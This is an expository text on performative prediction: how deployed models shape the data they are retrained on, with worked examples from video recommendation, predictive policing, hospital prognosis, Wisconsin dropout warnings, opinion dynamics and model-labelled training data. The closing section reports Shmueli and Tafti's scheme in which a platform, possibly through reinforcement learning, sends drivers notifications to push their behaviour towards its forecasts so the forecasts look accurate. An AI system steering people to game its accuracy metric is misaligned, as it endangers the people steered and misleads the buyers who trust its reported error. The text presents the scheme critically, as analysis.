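Suppose a video site predicts the probability θ that a visitor will watch a particular film, and for simplicity makes the same prediction for everyone. The higher the prediction, the more prominently the site displays the film, so the actual probability is

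p = 0.3 + 0.5θ.

The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the visitor watches the film and 0 otherwise. The single prediction that minimises the average loss over a set of records is the average of y, so the site retrains by setting θ to the share of visitors who watched in the last round.

| | Prediction θ | Share who watch | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
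| After one retraining | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.270 |
| After two | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| After three | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.248 |
| In the limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

### Stable and optimal models

When the site predicts 60%, 60% of visitors watch the film, so retraining doesn't change the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A model θ_S is stable if it minimises L(θ, θ_S) over all θ, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data θ_S produces. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it minimises L(θ, θ), the loss of each model on the data it produces itself.

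In the film example,

L(θ, θ) = p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = 0.3 − 0.1θ.

Raising the prediction always lowers the loss, so the optimal prediction is 1. The site then displays the film as prominently as it can, and 80% of visitors watch it. The optimal model isn't stable, because a site that retrained on this data would lower its prediction to 0.8, and further retraining would move it back towards 0.6.

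An institution can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under that model, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. To check whether it is optimal, the institution has to know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never show a reason to change it. For example, an analyst with data collected under a prediction of 0.6 would calculate a loss of 0.24 for that prediction and 0.40 for a prediction of 1. She would reject the prediction of 1, although deploying it would reduce the loss to 0.20. The invented lender had the same problem when everyone gamed its score. Its retraining settled on a cut-off of 64, although a cut-off of 69 would have made no errors.

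### Why retraining converges

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It depends on three numbers.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The left side is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of data, the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one set into the other. The right side contains the distance between the two models' parameters. In the film example, changing the prediction by 0.1 changes the share who watch by 0.05, so ε = 0.5.

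The other two numbers, γ and β, describe the loss function. As a model's parameters move away from the best fit, the slope of the loss must increase by at least γ per unit of distance, a property called strong convexity. The slope must also change by at most β when either a record or the parameters change by one unit, a property called smoothness. For squared error in the film example, the slope is 2(θ − y), so β and γ both equal 2.

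If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_S‖.

The proof compares two models a distance d apart, each retrained on the data it produces. At the best fit for the first model's data, the average slope of the loss is zero. The second model's data differ by at most εd, so the slope on those data at the same point is at most βεd. Since the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the best fit, the best fit for the second model's data is at most βεd/γ away. If βε/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining must lead them to the same point.

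In the film example, εβ/γ is 0.5, so each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 0.6. Six rounds bring it within 0.01 of that value. In the traffic example, the outcome moves as far as the forecast does, so the ratio is 1 and the swings never shrink.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Strong convexity matters more here than in ordinary machine learning, where its main benefit is faster training. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. If θ is even slightly positive, y is positive too, and retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1. The model keeps switching between the two extremes, however small ε is.

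Stable and optimal models are close together if people react weakly. Suppose changing a record by one unit changes the loss by at most K, and the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is d. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. Moving to its own data can lower the optimal model's loss by at most Kεd. Since it ends up with a loss no higher than the stable model's, Kεd must be at least γd²/2, which gives

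d ≤ 2Kε/γ.

For the film, K = 1, so the limit on the distance is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. If display mattered less, with p = 0.48 + 0.2θ, the stable prediction would still be 0.6 but the optimal one would be only 0.633. Their losses would be 0.2400 and 0.2393, so the site would gain almost nothing by looking for the optimum.

These results assume that the institution sees enough data in each round to retrain almost perfectly. With limited data, it can deploy every small update or collect more records before changing the public model. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying every update works particularly well when people react weakly to the model, and waiting works better when they react more strongly. Waiting also reduces the number of deployments but takes more data overall.

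It is hard to know whether a real population meets the condition on ε. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation that started with real credit data but used an assumed formula for how applicants would react. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica doubts that small changes to a model always have small effects. Staff who oversee a model's predictions may stop trusting it if an update visibly conflicts with what they expect. They might then make all the decisions themselves, even if the update was small and made the model more accurate.

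### Learning and steering

An institution can lower its loss by fitting people's present behaviour better or by changing their behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If φ is the current model and θ a new one,

L(θ, θ) = L(θ, φ) + [L(θ, θ) − L(θ, φ)].

The term L(θ, φ) measures how well the new model fits the present data, and the bracket measures the effect of changing the data. When the video site moves from its stable prediction of 0.6 to the optimal prediction of 1, the calculation is

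0.20 = 0.40 − 0.20.

A prediction of 1 fits the present audience much worse than a prediction of 0.6, with a loss of 0.40 instead of 0.24. Displaying the film more prominently then lowers the loss by 0.20, which is more than the 0.16 added by the worse fit.

Steering can also happen by accident and make the loss higher than it would otherwise have been. When the site first retrained, raising its prediction from 0 to 0.3, it expected from its records that the loss would fall from 0.30 to 0.21. The loss fell only to 0.27, because the higher prediction gave the film a better position and more people watched it than the site expected.

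The model with the lower loss is also the less accurate forecast. When the site predicts 0.6, exactly 60% of visitors watch the film, but when it predicts 1, only 80% do. For a yes/no outcome, the expected squared error divides into

(θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the site knew p exactly, and it is largest when p is 0.5. At a prediction of 0.6, the two terms are 0 and 0.24. At a prediction of 1, they are 0.04 and 0.16. By predicting 1, the site makes its forecast less accurate but its visitors' behaviour easier to predict.

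Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues examined this side effect in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), using a model that includes the film example as a special case. They measured the gap between predictions and the actual rate, and the gap between the actual rate and what it would be if predictions had no influence. If outcomes move towards predictions, minimising the loss after deployment tends to push both the prediction and the outcome towards an extreme. Once the actual rate rises by half a point or more for each point added to the prediction, the prediction that minimises this loss is typically 0 or 1. In their model, ordinary retraining creates neither gap if the population starts in equilibrium.

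The comparison reverses if outcomes move away from predictions, as they do with traffic. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time when predictions have no influence, but has probability p = 0.85 − 0.5θ when people react to a prediction θ. A forecaster who relies on the old records will predict 70%, and the event will then happen only 50% of the time. The optimal prediction is 55%, which leads to a rate of 57.5%. Here, allowing for the reaction makes the forecast more accurate and disturbs the outcome less. If a forecaster updates so quickly that people are still responding to the previous prediction, steering the outcome helps only later predictions.

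Squared error measures how close a prediction is to the outcome, regardless of whether the outcome is good. Suppose the film example were about pupils dropping out of school, and teachers gave up on those whom the model rated likely to leave. Moving from the stable prediction to the optimal one would improve the model's score but raise the drop-out rate from 60% to 80%. Perdomo notes that an institution can avoid this by choosing a loss that depends on the outcome it wants. The institution then has to decide what that outcome should be.

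Forecasts can also match outcomes on average and still be useless. In Perdomo's example of an event whose probability jumps at a forecast of 50%, the randomised forecasts do this because they leave the event as uncertain as a coin toss. Their loss is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in the example, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would have a loss of only 0.01.

### When people react strongly or abruptly

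Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This is true even when the ratio is only slightly above 1, the model is trained with squared error and the population reacts linearly. The result describes the worst case for models with many parameters. In the film example, the site could still find a stable prediction by trying values between 0 and 1.

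Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting an institution choose at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data that the whole mixture produces. They prove that many ordinary training methods generate stable mixtures for any distribution map. A method only needs to have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

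This result covers the abrupt reactions that the earlier theorem excludes. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction can determine whether a student gets help. As an extreme case, suppose an outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1, and it is completely wrong every time. Retraining on all outcomes so far, after an initial prediction of 0, gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, which approach 0.5. The average loss approaches 0.25, the best a single prediction could do on the same outcomes. If a school or court uses a mixture, two identical people may get different predictions because of a random draw.

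Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model but adds a penalty for large predictions. Suppose the video site now predicts how many minutes people will spend on a film, and a prediction of f leads to an average of 2 + 1.5f. Retraining from 0 gives predictions of 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, and they go on growing without limit. If the site minimises the squared error plus δf², where δ is the strength of the penalty, each retraining gives

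(2 + 1.5f) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 1, the prediction settles at 4 minutes. People then watch for 8 minutes on average, so the model is wrong by a factor of two. The 2 in the formula is what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as the quality of the film. The model may still be useful for ranking films. For three films with stable signals of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, the predictions settle at 2, 4 and 6 minutes, which is the right order.

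The order can change if some films benefit more than others from prominent display. If the film with a signal of 1 gained 1.8 minutes instead of 1.5 for every minute predicted, its prediction would settle at 5, above that of the film with a signal of 2. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a heavier penalty can eliminate the stable models that an institution cares about.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining when the reaction is linear. In the original film example, the first three predictions were 0, 0.3 and 0.45. The second increase was half the first, so each point added to the prediction must raise the share who watch by half a point. The stable prediction is therefore 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. With only 1,000 visitors per round, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.07. It would also be wrong if something else had changed the audience between rounds.

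### Memory, outside drift and changing categories

In the basic theory, the data depend only on the model in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that under this assumption the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed, which rules out habituation.

When a population has memory, a change that lowers the loss in the long run can raise it at first. Suppose the film's audience moves only halfway towards its new level in each round. If the site raises its prediction from 0.6 to 1, the share who watch will be 70%, then 75%, then 77.5%. The loss will be 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.225, so it will exceed the old 0.24 for two rounds and stay below it from the third. Several researchers have extended the theory to populations with memory. Tsoy and colleagues include gradual adjustment in their model, and Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every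 model deployed so far.

The basic theory also attributes every change in the data to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside drift by writing the data in round t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is data that the model does not affect and αₜ is its share of the total. If at least a share α of the data is always unaffected, the condition for convergence relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). The unaffected data steady the retraining, but if they change over time, the stable model moves too.

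Suppose 40% of visitors reach the film through an outside link, so the site's display doesn't influence them, and 60% of them watch it. The stable prediction is still 0.6. If the share of these visitors who watch suddenly drops to 25%, the stable prediction falls to 0.4, and retraining quickly approaches it with predictions of 0.46, 0.418 and 0.405. But if the share switches between 60% and 25% every round, retraining always lags one round behind. The predictions end up alternating between about 0.45 and 0.55, and each is further from the current stable prediction than a constant 0.5 would be. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data is therefore a poor policy when outside conditions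 change fast and unpredictably.

None of these extensions covers what the philosopher Ian Hacking called "looping effects". Hacking argued that people may change when experts classify them, and that the experts may then have to revise the classification. A distribution map can represent a change in how many people fit a category such as "at risk of dropping out", but it cannot represent a change in what counts as being at risk, because it takes the category as given. If the meaning of the category changes, records from before and after the change may carry the same label but describe different things, and comparing a model's loss on the two sets would mean little.

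### The theory and the Lucas critique

Perdomo sees the question of whether anyone can predict social events as central to the Lucas critique as well. The distribution map D(θ) corresponds to Lucas's θ(λ), but θ means something different in each. In D(θ), θ is the institution's model, which corresponds to Lucas's policy rule λ, and D(θ) describes how people behave under that model. The analyst who calculates a loss of 0.40 for a prediction of 1 makes the mistake Lucas described, because she evaluates a new rule using behaviour recorded under the old one.

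A stable model also resembles an economy with rational expectations, in which people's beliefs about the future match what happens when they act on those beliefs. Lucas took this idea from John Muth, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it back to Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem. Some economists hoped rational expectations would settle the problem of self-defeating forecasts.

In the economists' version, the public reacts to a single forecast or policy for the whole economy, whereas in performative prediction each person may react to a prediction about herself, and both her features and her outcome can change. Machine learning models also leave some uncertainty even when nobody reacts to them, which is why stable and optimal models can differ. In the traffic example, a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right and has no loss, so steering people could not improve it. The video site cannot be sure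 whether a given visitor will watch the film even when its probability is perfectly accurate, but it can reduce that uncertainty by changing what visitors do.

Unlike Lucas's approach, a distribution map doesn't require an account of how people make decisions, so it can describe both gaming and spillovers. But data collected under one model provide no information about the data another would produce unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as a limit on ε or a linear response.

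The convergence theorem shows when the frequent refitting that Lucas described will converge, but it doesn't help anyone choose between policies. Once the video site reaches 0.6, its prediction no longer varies, so further retraining gives it no new information about what would happen at 1.

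## Feedback loops in retraining and evaluation

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data that people later use to train or evaluate it. The term covers at least three things. Police who patrol where a model expects crime will record crime there and miss it elsewhere, whether or not the patrols change how much crime people commit. A hospital that withholds treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome changes how long they live. When people post photographs online that a model has tagged, the tags become training data for somebody else's model. A distribution map can represent all three loops, but the loops produce different errors and need different remedies.

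### Recording only where the model looks

A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Its records show only which accepted applicants defaulted, so retraining reduces the number of people the model wrongly accepts but not the number it wrongly rejects.

In policing, errors of this kind can grow. Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), represent a model's training data as an urn of balls in two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. The police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is therefore both the record of past crime and the forecast that directs the next patrol.

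Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 20% chance of discovering a crime. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, A will receive about 60% of the patrols and account for about 60% of the discoveries. On average, the ratio of balls in the urn stays at 60 to 40, however much data the police collect.

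If the neighbourhoods differ, the model exaggerates the difference. In this example, a patrol has a 20% chance of discovering a crime in A and a 30% chance in B. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and the police send out 1,000 patrols between updates. The figures leave out chance variation.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of balls afterwards | B's share with the correction |
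|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 429 | 571 | 86 | 171 | 61.2% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 388 | 612 | 78 | 184 | 63.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 361 | 639 | 72 | 192 | 65.9% | 58.3% |
| In the limit | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 100% | 60% |

Giving neighbourhood B 60% of patrols would match the difference in crime. Without a correction, the model gives B more than 60% in the second round and keeps raising its share, because B gets more patrols and each patrol there also finds more crime. In the long run, the neighbourhood with more crime gets every patrol, even if the crime rates are as close as 10% and 11%.

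The long-run outcome can take a long time to appear, though. In this example, B's share takes more than 300 rounds to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 11%, the ratio of B's balls to A's doubles only after the number of A's balls has grown about a thousandfold. But if a police force always patrols the neighbourhood with the most balls, whichever neighbourhood starts ahead will get every patrol from the first day, even if it has less crime.

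In round 4, the police sent 64% of patrols to B, and 73% of the crimes they found were there. An analyst who compared the forecasts with these new records would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had underestimated crime in B, when its forecasts were already sending too many patrols there.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries, and more of them where patrols are more frequent. With two neighbourhoods, the police can keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. If p is B's share, the balls they add for B and A are in the ratio

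p · 0.3 · (1 − p) : (1 − p) · 0.2 · p.

The factor p(1 − p) appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels, so the ratio is always 3 to 2 and B's share approaches 60%. The method works only if police patrol both places at least some of the time, because if p reaches 1, they learn nothing more about A.

Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop but do not eliminate it. If residents of A and B also reported 100 and 150 crimes per round, regardless of where patrols went, B's share would settle at about 69% without the correction. The American Mathematical Society cautions that adjusting one algorithm cannot solve the fundamental problem with predictions based on current crime reports. The correction accounts for how many patrols went to a neighbourhood, but not for whom the officers chose to stop or which offences they looked for.

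The evidence for this loop in policing comes mostly from calculations and simulations. AMS describes a simulation by Lum and Isaac in which the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places once they added arrests from the areas it had targeted. Ensign and colleagues used a mathematical model and simulated patrols. Neither study followed a police force acting on its own forecasts for years. In a real force, commanders may overrule the model, and patrols may deter some of the crime they would otherwise have found. The studies identify a real flaw in the method, but they cannot show how much damage it has done.

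### When an accurate model does harm

If a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, their loans become harder to repay, and some applicants will default because of the higher rate. Better records would not fix this, because the defaults did happen.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examined how this kind of loop appears to a hospital that monitors its model. Hospitals often do this with a measure called the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

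Their example is a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

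| Patients alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Without radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

When the centre treated everyone, 120 of the 200 patients survived. Under the new rule only 100 survive, so 20 more die. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups differ more than before. A manager who watched only the AUC would think the model works better in practice than in testing.

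Checking the model's calibration, meaning whether half of the patients with a predicted 50% chance of survival actually survive, would reveal that something had changed, because only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But if the centre responds by retraining, the new model will predict 70% and 30%, fit the new records perfectly and lead to the same decisions, which makes it performatively stable. The new records also include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they contain no evidence that treatment would help.

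*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. Better machines might later make the treatment worthwhile for them, but the hospital would not notice because it no longer gives them ECMO.

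Records can mislead even when a prediction does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome from cases where it changes only how the outcome comes about. Doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Her death seems to confirm the prediction, but the doctors cannot tell from it whether treatment would have failed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from.

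### When a useful warning looks wrong

Acting on a warning can also prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk. Without further help, 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would be readmitted within a month, giving the model an AUC of 0.70. The hospital starts sending nurses to visit the high-risk patients, and their readmission rate falls to 10%. The visits prevent 30 readmissions, but the model's AUC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing.

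If the hospital drops the model because of its score, the readmissions will return. If it retrains the model, the new version will predict low risk for everyone, the visits will stop, and 40% of the first group will be readmitted again. With monthly retraining, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 10%, much as the traffic forecasts did. Past targeting contaminates the data, as it did with the pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them, but here the model's own warnings cause the contamination.

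A change in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a model that divides patients into two groups.

| Treated before deployment | Treated after deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
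| Nobody | Only patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a bad predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only patients with a bad predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |

In each row only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group has moved away from the other or towards it. The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the nurses' visits in the last.

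They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that makes care better or worse must therefore lose its calibration, at least until someone retrains it.

These results assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In calculations with a range of plausible treatment effects, harmful models sometimes raised their AUC by more than 0.1. The researchers recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without proper testing. The AUC can also fall because a model is poor. Liu and colleagues report that an outside evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening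 reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Low scores like these could partly reflect successful treatment, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, so a low AUC alone does not show that a model is poor.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched a system that predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14, will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 characteristics, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. The department recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but does not require it. The system's main users are counsellors deciding which new ninth-graders need help.

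*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with records of over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The system ranked students well. About 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk and about 90% of students statewide.

The system calculates a continuous risk score and then divides it into categories. To test whether the high-risk label helped students, the researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares students just above and just below a cut-off. These students are almost alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is evidence of the label's effect. The label seems to have raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%. The researchers could not rule out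 that the label had no benefit, even in schools that used the system actively. The method applies only to students near a cut-off, and it estimates the effect of being in a higher risk category, not of having the system at all.

The accuracy figures do not narrow that interval. If the effect is in percentage points and applies to the whole high-risk group, between 58% and 72% of these students would have graduated without the label. Any figure in that range is far below 97%, so the system would have ranked students well whether it helped them a lot, had no effect or harmed them slightly.

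The result may have been weak because schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help. Trials elsewhere give this idea some support. In one trial of early warning systems, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change, and the schools had considerable trouble putting the systems into practice. Georgia State University, by contrast, tested advice as well as predictions. Students in its six-year randomised trial of a data-based advising programme had a graduation rate seven percentage points higher, according to Liu and colleagues.

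Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual predictions. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated that the characteristics of a student's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full model. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculate that choosing students by their surroundings would do at least as much good as choosing them by individual score. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", since the state could direct money or training to whole schools. The calculation assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. This may be wrong for some kinds of help, because the reminders in New York did little for the students least likely to act.

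### Predictions that reach other people

Someone looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. The next day, a stranger who looks at the same five products is likely to see a recommendation for that laptop. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) uses this example to illustrate how a platform can connect people who have never met. One person's behaviour becomes training data for a prediction that influences someone else.

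Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, studied what this could do to opinions. In their model, each person has an innate opinion x* between 0 and 1. In every round, a platform predicts her opinion as f and shows her matching content, which moves her to

(1 − β)x* + βf,

where β is her susceptibility to the platform. She then talks with her friends and repeatedly averages this starting opinion with theirs, giving their opinions a weight of α. The platform observes where everyone ends up and uses those opinions as its next predictions.

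Take two friends with innate opinions of 0 and 1, and let α be 0.5. Conversation alone reduces any gap between their starting opinions to a third, so without the platform they would settle at 0.33 and 0.67. If β is 0.8, the gap is 0.33 after the first round, 0.16 after the second and 0.11 after the third, and it approaches 0.09. Each round's predictions carry the effect of the last conversation into the next one. In general the final gap is

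(1 − β) / (3 − β),

which disappears as β approaches 1. Wu and colleagues proved that opinions converge in this way in any connected network, provided that everyone gives some weight to their friends and some to their own starting opinion. Without a platform, the same people would go on disagreeing.

As users move towards the platform's predictions, its errors shrink until every prediction is exactly right. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the system was learning more about its users.

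The platform can also carry influence to people who ignore their friends. If it cannot observe someone's opinion and instead predicts the average opinion of the people it can observe, a change in one of those strangers' opinions will affect that person through the prediction. A trial that assumed people influence each other only through friendships would miss this interference. The researchers also found that when a platform pushes one person towards an opinion, the effect on others is larger if they are also susceptible to the platform's predictions. Studies that treat the platform as fixed may therefore underestimate its influence.

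These results come from a model of opinions, and the size of the effect depends heavily on β. The researchers simulated a network of 2,163 users of the social network Pokec, starting from attitudes to smoking inferred from the users' profiles. Differences of opinion almost vanished over 30 rounds, but the average β was about 0.9, so predictions largely replaced people's own views. With a β of 0.2, the gap between the two friends would be 0.29, only slightly less than the 0.33 they would reach without a platform. The model also assumes that people always move towards predictions, but some resist when they notice that a company has targeted them.

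### Models that learn from other models' labels

A model's outputs can spread errors even if nobody's opinions or behaviour change. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that tags photographs. Some users post their pictures online with the model's tags, and the developer later collects those pictures to train the next version. Google's researchers were worried enough about this problem in machine translation to begin watermarking their system's output so they could recognise it.

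Suppose that in every round people label m new examples, the current model labels another k, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most that training can add to a bias already present in the data. Then the model's bias can never exceed that of the original data by more than

δ(m + k)/m.

Suppose the extra bias in the data settles at b. The model's extra bias is then at most b + δ. Only k of every m + k new examples have this bias, so in the worst case b = (b + δ)k/(m + k), which gives b = δk/m. Adding δ gives the limit on the model's extra bias, δ(m + k)/m. If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if they label a fifth, it is 5δ.

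A model that always chooses the most likely label can have a large δ. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of photographs of health workers are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photographs shows which is which. The model will tag them all as nurses. If it tags 80% of new photographs, the share tagged "nurse" will drift from 67% to 93%. A model that tagged a random two-thirds as nurses would add no bias, but it would tag 56% of the women correctly instead of 67%.

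Testing on new data would hide the problem. If an evaluator collects recent photographs and treats their tags as correct, the model that always outputs "nurse" will score 93%, because most of those tags came from the model itself. It scores 67% on the tags that people wrote.

Taori and Hashimoto tested their condition by simulating repeated rounds of labelling and retraining. When half the images in a set showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model labelled 80% of new images. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. Gender labels were much less stable. For activities where about 70% of the labels in the original data were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the share was 97%. The formula could not usefully limit this increase, because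 with such a large δ the limit was above 100%.

The condition also fails if δ is larger for later datasets than for the first. In an experiment with a small language model that chose the most probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the predicted limit. When the model instead sampled words in proportion to their probability, leaving out the least likely, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

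### Judging a deployed model by people's outcomes

Regulators in the United States and Europe recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that this guidance focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that followed it could keep the harmful radiotherapy rule and stop the useful nurse visits.

Aiming for accurate predictions can make people worse off. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* models a group facing a shared danger, whose members decide whether to trust predictions based on how accurate past ones were. In this setting, searching for stable, accurate predictions was highly likely to lead to the lowest possible social welfare.

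The most direct test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or clinics and compare the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients treated by the other doctors or clinics. In the radiotherapy example, a large enough trial would show that six-month survival had fallen from 60% to 50%, regardless of any change in the AUC.

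## Steering people towards what was predicted

People's reactions to targeting often make a model's predictions less accurate, but sometimes they make the predictions come true. The invented video site, for example, lowered its loss by promoting a film more heavily. A company in that position has a reason to change people's behaviour as well as to learn about it. How much this matters depends on whether companies or their software find such opportunities, and on how much people's behaviour changes.

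### Predict, then modify

Some companies sell forecasts of what people will do. In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) point out that a seller that can influence those people can make its forecasts look more accurate by pushing people towards what the model predicted.

In their invented example, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurance company. The companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the platform's app while driving. The platform then takes four steps.

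1. It takes a model that it has already trained on past records of drivers' app use.
2. It picks a sample of drivers, predicts how much each will use the app in a week's time, and gives the insurer the predictions.
3. During the week, it varies the number, type and form of the notifications it sends to each driver, so as to bring the driver's app use closer to the prediction.
4. At the end of the week, it compares the predictions with what the drivers did and shows the insurer the error.

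The platform could automate the third step with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the reward is higher when a driver's behaviour is closer to the prediction, the software will learn which notifications move behaviour in that direction. Shmueli and Tafti note that a team might set the reward this way deliberately, short-sightedly or by mistake. In each case, drivers with high predicted risk would get more distractions on the road.

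To see what the third step does to the error, let f(x) be the average behaviour of people with characteristics x if the platform leaves them alone, and f̂(x) the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

σ² + Bias² + Var(f̂),

where σ² is the variation among people with the same characteristics, and Bias is f(x) minus the average prediction. Var(f̂) measures how much the prediction would vary if the platform trained the model on different samples. If B is the platform's action, the error under do(B) becomes

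σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var(f̂).

CATE is the conditional average treatment effect, here the average change that the notifications cause, and σ̃² is the variation that remains. The platform can therefore reduce the error by shifting people's average behaviour to cancel the bias, or by making people behave more alike. A shift that opposes the bias reduces the error if it is smaller than twice the bias.

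Suppose a model is trained on a very large sample, so Var(f̂) is close to zero. It predicts that a group of drivers will use the app for 13 minutes per hour of driving, but they would average 10 minutes if left alone.

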